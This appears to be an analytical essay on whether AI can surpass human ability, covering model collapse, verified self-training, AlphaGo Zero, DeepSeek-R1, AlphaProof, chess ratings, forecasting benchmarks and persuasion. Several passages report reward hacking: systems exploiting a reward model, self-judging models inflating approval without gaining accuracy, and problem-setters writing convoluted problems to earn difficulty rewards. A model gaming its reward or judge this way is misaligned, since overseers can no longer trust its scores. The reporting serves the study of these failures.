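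In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026), Xie and Hu list measurable warning signs of collapse. The most frequent words become more probable, the number of distinct phrases falls, and performance on rare subjects drops early. They advise developers to keep some human data in every round and to avoid generating text at very low temperatures, which cut off unlikely words. They also suggest limiting synthetic data to 60 to 90 percent of training data for low-risk creative work and to 10 percent or less for medicine and law, but they give no evidence for these figures.

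### Models that review their own code

Code seems a promising kind of synthetic data because people normally review it before they accept it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested what happens when a model reviews the code it wrote.

They used four open models with 1.1 billion to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the model wrote programs and the team trained it further on 5,000 of them. Some runs had no review of the programs. Others used a fixed outside check, which accepted a program if it compiled, or if it was long enough and not too repetitive. In the remaining runs, the model reviewed its own work, keeping the quarter of its 20,000 programs that were most predictable to it or that it was most likely to label "good".

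The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved on HumanEval+, a test of short programming tasks, before the first round and after the fifth. For each type of review, it includes only the version that did best on this test.

| Model | Start | No review | Outside check | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
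| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model got much worse under every rule. Without review, Qwen2.5-Coder's score on a harder test of contest problems fell from 23.8 percent to zero.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model, but their results support this only weakly. Three of the four models did best on HumanEval+ with self-review. On MBPP+, a test of basic programming, two did best with no review. The outside checks were weak, since a program can compile and still give the wrong answer. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compiling check raised the share of accepted programs that ran properly from 33 to 90 percent, but the model still got worse. Replacing 5 percent of the training programs with fresh, verified ones didn't help either.

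The experiment's design may have made the decline worse. No run kept a large stock of human code, and each round trained the model for 3,000 steps on only 5,000 programs. Without review, more than half of the total drop in SantaCoder's and StarCoder2's HumanEval+ scores occurred in the first round, so some of the decline may have come from heavy training on a small set.

The team's mathematics shows more clearly why self-review can fail. Suppose 60 percent of a model's programs are faulty. A reviewer that accepts 90 percent of both good and faulty programs leaves the faulty share at 60 percent. A reviewer that accepts 90 percent of the good programs but only 30 percent of the faulty ones cuts that share to 33 percent. As a model's writing and judgement drift together, it may become less able to tell good programs from faulty ones. Song and colleagues prove that review by an AI stays close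 to outside review only while the two accept nearly the same programs and the outside standard still accepts a reasonable share of what the model writes.

### Why a closed loop learns nothing new about the world

If 100 tosses of a fair coin happen to come out 55 percent heads, a million tosses generated by a model fitted to them will also come out very close to 55 percent heads. The larger sample looks like much better evidence, but it describes the model rather than the coin, so any error in the original estimate remains. The data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, implies that when each model in a chain learns only from the one before, later models can't contain more information about the original source than the first one did.

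A closed loop can still change how a model uses what it has learned. In the earlier arithmetic example, a temperature of 0.5 raised the share of right answers from 60 to 81 percent. If the next model learns from those answers and generates its own at the same temperature, the share rises to 97 percent. But where 60 percent of writers share a false belief, the same loop cuts the share of true answers from 40 percent to 31, then 16, then 4. The loop amplifies the majority view because nothing in it checks whether that view is right.

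*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) describes a way to train image generators that fully prevents decline without new outside knowledge. This is only an apparent exception, because the training loop keeps the original real images in every round and so is not closed in the same sense.

A lack of new information limits models less in subjects such as mathematics, where a model might work out consequences of what it already knows. But if nobody checks the reasoning, the next model learns the mistakes along with the discoveries. Training on unchecked output is therefore not an extendible method by itself, and because rare material gets lost, it is more likely to move a model away from the best human work than beyond it. The extension premise doesn't depend on this kind of training, because developers can keep the human data, collect new observations, or add a verifier.

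## Models trained on their own checked output

The model makes many attempts at a task, a verifier accepts some of them, and the developer trains the model on the accepted attempts, then repeats the process. Most reinforcement learning works this way, though it usually also makes the rejected attempts less likely.

The verdicts matter because they come from outside the model. Suppose a model gives ten different answers to a question and cannot tell which is right. Training on all ten teaches it nothing, but a verifier can pick out the right one to train on. A loop with an outside verifier is therefore not closed, unlike the loops that lead to model collapse. In mathematics, the verifier adds no facts about the world, because the axioms already determine which proofs are valid, but it does a check that the model could not do reliably.

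Each verdict provides less information when the task is hard. An error-free yes-or-no verdict carries one bit if the model is right half the time, but an average of only 0.47 bits if the model is right 10 percent of the time and 0.08 bits if it is right 1 percent of the time.

### Wrong answers that pass

Real verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and 5 percent of the wrong ones. If the model is right 10 percent of the time, 1,000 attempts include 100 right answers, and 45 of the 900 wrong ones also pass, so 69 percent of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right only 1 percent of the time, about 50 wrong answers pass along with 10 right ones, and only 17 percent of the accepted answers are right. To keep that share at 69 percent, the checker could pass only about one in 220 wrong answers.

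A checker that works well on easy tasks can fail on hard ones. This matters for getting past human level because a model will at first rarely succeed at tasks that the best people find difficult.

Accuracy in later rounds depends on the kind of mistakes the checker makes. Suppose each new model is right as often as the answers it learned from. If the checker passes wrong answers at random, the model that began at 1 percent reaches 17, 80 and then 99 percent in three rounds. But if the checker always passes the same wrong answers, the second model's mistakes will be those same answers, they will all pass, and accuracy will stay at 17 percent. A checker that consistently passes the same wrong answers can therefore do more harm than one that makes random errors more often.

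### Go without human games

The classic success is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017 (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). The program started with random parameters and knew only the rules. Given a board position, its network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations, using the network to decide which continuations to explore. This search usually picked much stronger moves than the network's own first choices.

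When a game ended, the rules determined the winner. Training then brought the network's first choices closer to the moves the search had found, and its estimates of who would win closer to the actual results. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. Because the program played against itself, its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so the result of each game was hard to predict and therefore informative.

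After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. The team also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training.

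The team then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero network for 40 days on 29 million games. It reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, an earlier program that had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against Master, close to the number expected from their ratings, about 87. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variations that were new to them. DeepMind (2017) called it "arguably the strongest Go player in history".

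The network alone, without search, was rated only 3,055, so much of the program's strength came from run-time compute.

Learning from a verifier made an opaque network much better at Go than the best people, and a comparison network trained by imitation did much worse. But Go is unusually convenient for this method. The rules determine the winner of every finished game with certainty and almost no computation, and every game begins from the same empty board.

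### Checked answers and checked proofs

Developers later applied the method to language models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started with a model that had only been pretrained. They gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and a program compared its final answers with the known ones or ran its code against tests. The model, called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, made 16 attempts at each question, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the 16.

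If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, nothing distinguishes them and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens 19 percent of the time if each attempt has a 10 percent chance of being right, and 85 percent of the time if each has a 1 percent chance.

After about 5.3 million attempts, the model's score on a 2024 American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, well above the average human entrant. It also learned to write longer reasoning, check its steps and try other approaches, although the team gave it no worked examples at this stage. Guo and colleagues think that pretrained models already have much of this potential, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute bring it out. On that view, some of the gain came from making better use of what the model had learned from people.

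Comparing final answers can miss a flawed argument that ends in the right number. A proof checker avoids this by testing every step. AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check each step. The team pretrained its network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs.

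Mathematics has no single starting position, so the team also needed a large supply of problems. A language model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Even mistranslated problems were useful, because AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. This training took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. AlphaProof's success rate on problems kept out of training rose throughout.

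AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. Together with a separate geometry program, it earned a silver medallist's score, but it needed days of computing, far more time than the contestants had.

For each of the hardest problems, the system generated many variants and trained on them before trying again. On collections of Olympiad and university contest problems, this raised the share solved by 15 percentage points over a search using 12 chip-hours per problem, but it took tens or hundreds of chip-days per problem.

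In 2026, DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved decades-old mathematical problems, according to The Decoder. In its simplest version, a general language model writes proof steps, the proof assistant Lean checks them, and the model uses the error messages in its next attempt.

### Models that set their own problems

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof both relied on problems that people had written. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote its own. It wrote a short program and an input, and a computer ran the program to get the output. The model then had to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two, and the computer checked its answer. The model earned a reward for writing problems that it solved only some of the time, and the reward was higher the more often it failed. The "zero" refers only to this stage, since the model had already learned from human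 text in pretraining.

Loops like this often stall. *SPADE* (2026) reports that R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a model sets problems for another, levelled off after a few rounds. Bailey, Wen and colleagues found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) that one reason is that a problem-setter rewarded only for difficulty learns to write convoluted problems that teach the solver nothing useful. In their long runs, more than 80 percent of the problem-setter's theorems eventually ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or".

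They added a third role, a copy of the original model that scored each new problem for clarity and for relevance to a theorem the solver had not yet proved. Lean still checked the proofs, so the scorer's mistakes could waste effort but not make a false proof count as true. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more of 3,323 target theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. The comparison is uneven because the small model trained on these theorems and made about 1,600 attempts at each, while the large one made four. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same small model is a fairer comparison. In fewer than 80 rounds, self-play passed the level at which that method was projected to stop, and self-play's own projected limit was 7 percent higher.

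### What an imperfect checker teaches

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mathematically analyses a linear model trained on data checked by an imperfect verifier. The verifier accepts data close enough to its own estimate of the right answer. Each round of training moves the model a fixed fraction of the way towards that estimate, even if the estimate is wrong.

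Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 9, the model's estimate starts at 14, and each round of training halves the gap between the two estimates. The model's estimate moves to 11.5, 10.25, 9.63 and 9.31, and eventually settles at 9. After two rounds it is only 0.25 from the true value, but every later round increases the error. An unbiased verifier would have kept improving the model, while a badly biased one could have left it worse than it began.

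They also tested the idea on an image generator that had learned from only 500 pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, the generator drew new digits, a second network (the verifier) picked the most realistic 10 percent, and the generator trained on those. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of one trained on 60,000 real pictures. The verifier had seen all 60,000, so the generator had gained much of the verifier's knowledge just from which digits it accepted or rejected. Progress then stopped, and with verifiers trained on fewer pictures it stopped earlier or the digits got worse. With no verifier, the digits degraded badly.

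If the verifier is a person, this theory implies that the model converges on what the person believes. That would cap the model near human level on tasks where people's judgement is systematically wrong. A proof checker has no such bias, so the theory doesn't imply a human-level cap on proving theorems.

Making the checker stricter can increase the model's error. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a verifier that accepts any answer within a fixed tolerance of the truth. They found that some random variation in the model's answers helps. If the answers hardly vary, those that pass are mostly ones the model already gets right, so it learns little from them. With enough variation, a tight tolerance and many accepted answers, the error left over from pretraining shrinks by a constant factor each round. But if training updates only some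 of the model's parameters, errors in the others remain, and making the tolerance too tight can raise the total error because too few answers pass.

Training can also fail when the grader is sound. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a pass-or-fail grader. In one run, its success rate rose from 25 to 81 percent in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200, although the problems and the grader had not changed. Lin thinks the model narrowed to a few patterns that had earned rewards and lost its broader skill at writing code.

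The pattern appeared in repeated runs and at two model sizes. Keeping the best version from each round raised the average final score from 11.8 to 22.2 percent, and the update rule that DeepSeek used raised it to 20.7 percent, but scores still dropped suddenly when both were used. Training can avoid such a collapse, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps and finished far above its starting score. Lin's results show that the method can be hard to extend even with a reliable verifier.

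### When the judge is a model

When answers can't be checked automatically, developers often have a model judge them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school arithmetic problems whose correct answers were known but hidden from the judge. A model answered the questions, judged its own answers and trained on the ones it had approved. Its approval rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share of right answers stayed at about 20 percent, so by the end an approved answer was hardly more likely to be right than any other.

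Even when Zhou required agreement among judges built on models from three different families, the judges passed 55 percent of the wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approval, accuracy rose by about 3 points and approval did not become inflated, so the learning method did not cause the inflation.

When the judge had to commit to its own answer before considering the model's, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9 to 1.2 percent. But this judge accepts only answers that match its own, so it rejects correct answers to problems it gets wrong. The method worked because the judge could solve about 93 percent of these problems, and it would help much less with problems too hard for the judge.

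Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning in writing before it answered. When the model was allowed to reason in writing, it was right 76 to 88 percent of the time, and the gap between approval and accuracy fell to about 9 to 13 points. As in the checker example, the danger is greatest where the model is usually wrong.

Developers face the same problem with a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. Its scores reflect partly true quality and partly error. If the errors vary as much from answer to answer as the quality does, about half of the gain in score from choosing high-scoring answers is error. Further training keeps finding answers that the reward model scores too highly. Guo and colleagues used a reward model for general requests in a later version of their system, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps,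 because longer use led the system to exploit it. Zhou notes that earlier studies documented the problem well, and that combining several reward models reduces it but does not remove it.

### Which abilities have a good check

Verifiers for games, formal proofs and calculations with known answers are reliable and need little computation. Tests for programs are nearly as convenient, but a program can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests don't cover. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) observes that most self-play research focuses on code and mathematics because those fields have automatic verifiers.

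Other checks are reliable but slow or expensive. An experiment can show whether a drug binds to a protein, but if each one cost $100, checking as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in training would cost about $530 million. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and their model improved little there. A ten-year forecast can be checked perfectly, but only after ten years.

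The verifier for essays, business strategy or philosophical arguments is usually a person or a model that imitates people's judgements. Mathematics also depends on such judgement, because Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

Researchers are trying to do without an outside verifier on these tasks. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) train the judge alongside the model, using pairs of answers in which one should be better than the other. For example, they assume that an answer built up from smaller parts is better than one written in a single attempt. Their method beat competing methods by an average of 8.0 points on tasks without a clear verifier and 4.2 points on tasks with one. It was still improving after ten rounds, while the others got worse after two. The assumption about which answer is better acts as a weak verifier, and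 it may stop being true as the model improves. *G-Zero* (2026), which also attempts self-play on open-ended writing, still treats robust filtering as essential to avoid model collapse.

### Whether the ability carries over

A good verifier for one ability would matter much more if the gains spread to other abilities, and some do. Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models only on programming puzzles the models wrote themselves, and their average mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Conventional reinforcement learning on code raised the mathematics scores of comparable models by only 0.65 points on average. However, mathematics and code both have clear right answers, so the gains spread only to a similar ability.

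Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested transfer to less closely related data. Starting from random parameters, one network wrote programs, a computer ran them, and a second network learned to predict the output. The second network never trained on text, images or speech, yet its predictions of all three improved along a smooth scaling law as compute increased. Progress was much slower when programs were chosen at random. The team used web text and DNA to pick the training settings, which let in a little outside information. The network probably learned general patterns such as repetition and nesting, but running more programs would not teach it facts such as the capital of France.

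Lin found that the gains on the training problems did not carry over to harder problems or to problems in languages other than English.

The step from checkable to uncheckable tasks is the most important one for AI+, and DeepSeek's results give some direct evidence about it. While developing the model that followed R1-Zero, the team tested it before and after a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning:

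| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest, percent right) | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Codeforces (programming contest, rating) | 1,534 | 1,687 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions, percent right) | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, win rate) | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests, score) | 77.0 | 73.2 |

The scores rose a lot in mathematics but changed much less on general requests, where some rose and others fell. A later stage, which added the reward model, raised the AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6 and the Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3. So the model improved at open-ended requests mainly when its training included a stand-in for people's preferences. Those gains are uncertain because both tests use a language model as the judge.

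## What happened after machines matched people at single tasks

Chess programs overtook the best people about 20 years ago, and Go programs did so in 2017. If something about the human level stopped machines from improving, their later results should show it.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, has estimated how long machines took to go from beginner level to the level of the best person. For chess it used Elo ratings, under which a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much.

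AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a beginner's rating as about 800 and the highest rating any person has reached as 2882. The first complete chess program, from 1957, seems to have played at about a beginner's level. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not prove a higher rating. AI Impacts therefore says machines passed the highest human rating in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list.

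*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses 1994 as the year AI reached the level of the best human players, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) uses 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

ImageNet, a large collection of pictures sorted into categories, is used to test image recognition. A contestant gets five guesses at the category of each picture. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) reports that five untrained people typically got 19 percent of the pictures wrong. A neural network beat them in 2012, getting 15.3 percent wrong. The better of two people who had studied the categories got 5.1 percent wrong, and a network got 4.5 percent wrong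 in 2015.

| Task | Beginner level | Best-person level | Years between | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | Still improving |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | Perfect play found in 2007 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 | Still improving in 2020 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Slower improvement to 2020 |

The dates are rough. AI Impacts could not find the source of the 1957 chess rating and took most of the draughts dates from Wikipedia. A simple explanation for the short crossing in image recognition is that everyone practises recognising things from birth, so an untrained person is hardly a beginner.

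### Whether progress slowed at the human mark

The Swedish rating list covers chess programs both below and above human level. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, it began in 1984 with a program rated 1631. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) reports the first program rated above 3600.

| Period | Rating at start | Rating at end | Points gained per year |
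|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1984 | 800 | 1631 | 31 |
| 1984–2006 | 1631 | 2902 | 58 |
| 2006–2020 | 2902 | 3558 | 47 |
| 2020–2023 | 3558 | 3610 | 17 |

Programs improved a little more slowly after passing the best people, but they kept improving at that rate for 14 years. Progress slowed sharply after 2020, when programs were nearly 700 points above the highest rating any person has had. The 2023 figure is uncertain because the program had played only 297 games.

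Chess programs have continued to improve. Pohl (2026), who runs long matches between them, found that the November 2026 version of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, was 109 points better than the June 2023 version. Stockfish's developers put the gain from version 18 to version 19 at up to 44 points, while Pohl measured 30.

The gap between chess programs and people is now very large, though hard to express as a number. In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen led the human rankings with 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Pohl gives the newest Stockfish 3920, 1,116 points more. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Carlsen would draw about one game in 300 and lose the rest, but Pohl warns that ratings of programs have not been realistic on the human scale since programs became superhuman. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives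 Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for variants of chess that shuffle the starting positions of the pieces.

Handicap games measure the gap more directly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on a program that begins each game without one of its rooks. In blitz games, mostly with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. People make better use of the extra rook when they have time to think. In slow games against much weaker opponents, the program's performance rating was only 2321. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core computer, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the thinking time, or about 7 seconds against two hours.

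*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30 to 50 percent of the improvement in chess programs to faster hardware and the rest to better algorithms. Chess programs therefore passed people partly because programmers kept improving the method, as the extension premise requires.

The early chess record is weak evidence about opaque systems, though, because the programs that first beat the champions judged positions by rules that programmers had written and could read and change. Later results are more relevant. Leela Chess Zero, the program that passed 3600 in 2023, is a neural network that, according to The Spectator, follows the ideas behind DeepMind's AlphaZero. In Go, AlphaGo Zero easily beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Ke Jie months earlier.

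Human Go players also improved, starting about 18 months after AlphaGo's success, according to a study by Shin, Kim and Kim that the essayist Henrik Karlsson describes. That was when Leela Zero, an openly available Go program, let players examine a strong machine's reasoning for themselves. Centuries of professional play had evidently not brought people to the limit of what a human brain can do at Go.

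### When the test has a top score

Progress in draughts did stop. In 2007 a Canadian team proved that either player can force a draw from the starting position, so no program can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. AI Impacts notes that a program could still get better at beating people who make mistakes.

Perfect play in draughts ends in a draw, which can make two unequal players look equal. Chinook and Tinsley drew all six games of the match, as two perfect players would have, so the match could not show which was better. Tinsley may well have been close to perfect, which would make draughts an example of a person near the limit. But that limit comes from the rules of draughts, and in chess and Go the best people turned out to be far below the best machines.

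Chess programs may be getting closer to a similar limit. Pohl starts his games from openings chosen to prevent draws, yet 63 percent of the 39,000 games in his latest results were drawn, and White won all but 41 of the rest. If nearly every game ends in the result that its opening makes likely, a better program has few chances to outscore a weaker one, so its rating rises more slowly. The programs still make mistakes, though. The Spectator describes a position that Stockfish assessed as almost certainly won for White, although Leela had found a way to defend it.

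On ImageNet, improvement slowed soon after networks reached the human score. The labels are a more likely cause than a ceiling at human level. People labelled the pictures and sometimes got them wrong, or chose one of several reasonable answers. If 3 percent of the labels are wrong, a program that recognises every picture correctly will still be marked wrong on 3 percent of them, so a network with a 4.5 percent error rate can improve its score by only 1.5 points. By 2020 the best networks agreed more closely with a new, more careful set of labels than the original labels did.

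The human score was also a poor benchmark. It came from one person who labelled 1,500 pictures, so chance alone could shift it by about 0.6 points, as much as the gap between that person and the 2015 network. Nobody trains for years to label ImageNet pictures, so nobody knows how well a talented specialist would do. In *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, Kolbeinn Karlsson traces the widely repeated claim that AI passed people at image recognition in 2015 to this contest and rejects it. The result is weak evidence that machines went past people, and equally weak evidence that they stopped at human level.

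### When people provide the training signal

ImageNet networks also learn from labels that people chose. If the people who labelled the pictures regularly confused two breeds of dog, a network trained on their labels would learn to confuse them too. A better network would copy the mistake more faithfully and score higher on the test.

A developer can test whether the training signal causes a ceiling by changing the signal. DeepMind did this with Go, where learning from game results produced a stronger player than learning to predict experts' moves. It is harder to tell why the chess network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 plateaued, because nobody trained the same network on game results.

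Changing the training signal is harder when nothing can replace human judgement. No rule determines which of two essays is better, so if a model's essays stop improving, the cause could be the limits of its human judges, and a developer would have trouble telling whether it was.

### Forecasting

Some tasks might have a ceiling near the human level because the world is too unpredictable for anyone to do much better. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that there are few real-world tasks in which human limitations matter as much as in chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests or at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the forecasters work in teams with simple software. *AI is not normal technology* disputes both predictions.

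Luck makes forecasters hard to compare. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70 percent and scores 0.21 on average, while a slightly worse one says 60 percent and scores 0.22. Luck makes the difference between their scores vary by about 0.09 from one question to the next, so it would take about 340 such questions to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Two forecasters who seem equally good may therefore differ in skill but have answered too few questions for the difference to show.

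The largest comparison of AI with people at forecasting is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. As Epoch AI explains, its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and others from databases of figures such as economic statistics and share prices. The institute compares the models with *superforecasters*, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier tournaments.

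In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap between the two had probably closed, sooner than some people had expected. The institute's earlier update, *How well can large language models predict the future*, quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who had predicted it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who had predicted one or two.

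Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputes the result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and have not taken part since. To compare them with newer models, the institute has to adjust statistically for the difference in questions, and the adjustment becomes less reliable every month. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions with known answers are mostly short-term or drawn from databases, where AI has built-in advantages.

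AI has done worse against professionals who are still competing. The forecasting site Metaculus holds regular contests between AI systems and professional forecasters, and *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results for four quarters, in which zero would be a tie and a negative score means that the professionals won:

| Quarter | AI systems against professionals | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
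| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The ranges overlap, so the professionals' lead may not have grown, but it did not shrink. By May 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the AI systems were approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of all Metaculus users but were still well behind the professionals.

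Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a different problem with ForecastBench. On questions from markets, forecasters receive the current market price and could repeat it as their forecast. By 11 August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough answered questions to judge, 442 did worse than the market price. If all 527 were as good as the price, about 26 would appear to beat it by luck at the usual 5 percent standard. After Dominus allowed for this, none appeared to beat it. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast.

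The strongest people and the strongest machines both ended up near the market price, which is the best support for Narayanan and Kapoor. But neither could have beaten the price if it was already close to the best possible forecast, and the results do not show whether it was. Parity with superforecasters is also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. A clear and lasting lead for AI over professionals would refute it, but nobody has yet measured one.

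### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is about what people do, not just what they say they believe. Someone may agree in conversation that an investment is sound but not put any savings into it. A fair test would have to give people something real to lose and compare AI with people who persuade for a living.

A developer can train a model to persuade by using listeners' reactions, without limiting it to the listeners' own skill. Persuasion succeeds when the listener does what the persuader wanted, so the reactions show directly whether the model succeeded. A person's judgement of an essay, by contrast, may be mistaken.

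There must be some limit to how far a conversation can change someone's mind, especially against that person's own interests. If AI levelled off at persuasion, reaching that limit would be the more likely cause. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction can be right only if the best human persuaders are already close to it. Long practice is only weak evidence that they are, since the best Go players were still well short of what was possible after centuries of professional play.

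### What games can show about other abilities

In games like chess and Go, the rules determine exactly who won, and a computer can simulate as many games as its owner can pay for. AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million games against itself and learn from a reliable result each time. Checking that many election forecasts would mean waiting for millions of elections. Testing a model on past elections is quicker, but *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the results often leaks into such tests.

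Game records are good evidence that machine progress need not stop at the level of the best people. They are much weaker evidence about how quickly machines will pass people at law or medicine, where judging results is slow, expensive or open to dispute. Even on tasks with clear scores, machines took anywhere from 3 to 49 years to pass people.

The AI Impacts studies also cover only tasks at which machines had matched the best people by 2020. They exclude any task at which progress had stalled just below that level, so they cannot show how often such stalls happen.

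## General-purpose models against the best human experts in 2025 and 2026

A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT uses the same parameters to answer legal questions, write software and work on mathematics, whereas a chess program plays only chess. In July 2025 the best general-purpose models failed to solve almost all of the hardest problems in a leading mathematics test. By December 2026 such models had proved theorems that no person had managed to prove.

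### Test scores

That test was Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI runs. Mathematicians wrote its problems, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. The best model scored about 5 percent when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

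Such a score suggests that the model can match specialists in many branches of mathematics at once, which hardly any mathematician could do. But the problem writers already knew the answers, so even a perfect score could not show that a model had gone beyond what people have worked out. Once scores are near the maximum, the test also can't rank later models.

Humanity's Last Exam covers many subjects. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8 percent when they introduced it in 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, with tools allowed. The first score was low partly because the makers kept only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. If they built a new exam the same way today, the best models would score badly on that too. The exam is therefore useful for tracking progress but poor for comparing models with people. The comparison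 is also difficult because no person would do well on the whole exam. An expert on ancient languages, for example, would be guessing at most of the chemistry.

Because the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, it can track progress after any one of them is saturated. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, or about four months of progress at the earlier rate. The index shows that models are still improving, but its scale doesn't mark human ability, so it can't show how they compare with the best people.

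Open problems are better evidence, because nobody has an answer for the model to reproduce.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln x for every number from 2 to a billion predicts about 50,849,200 primes, roughly 1,700 more than the true count of 50,847,534. The hypothesis implies that the error in predicting the number of primes up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is about 31,600 when x is a billion.

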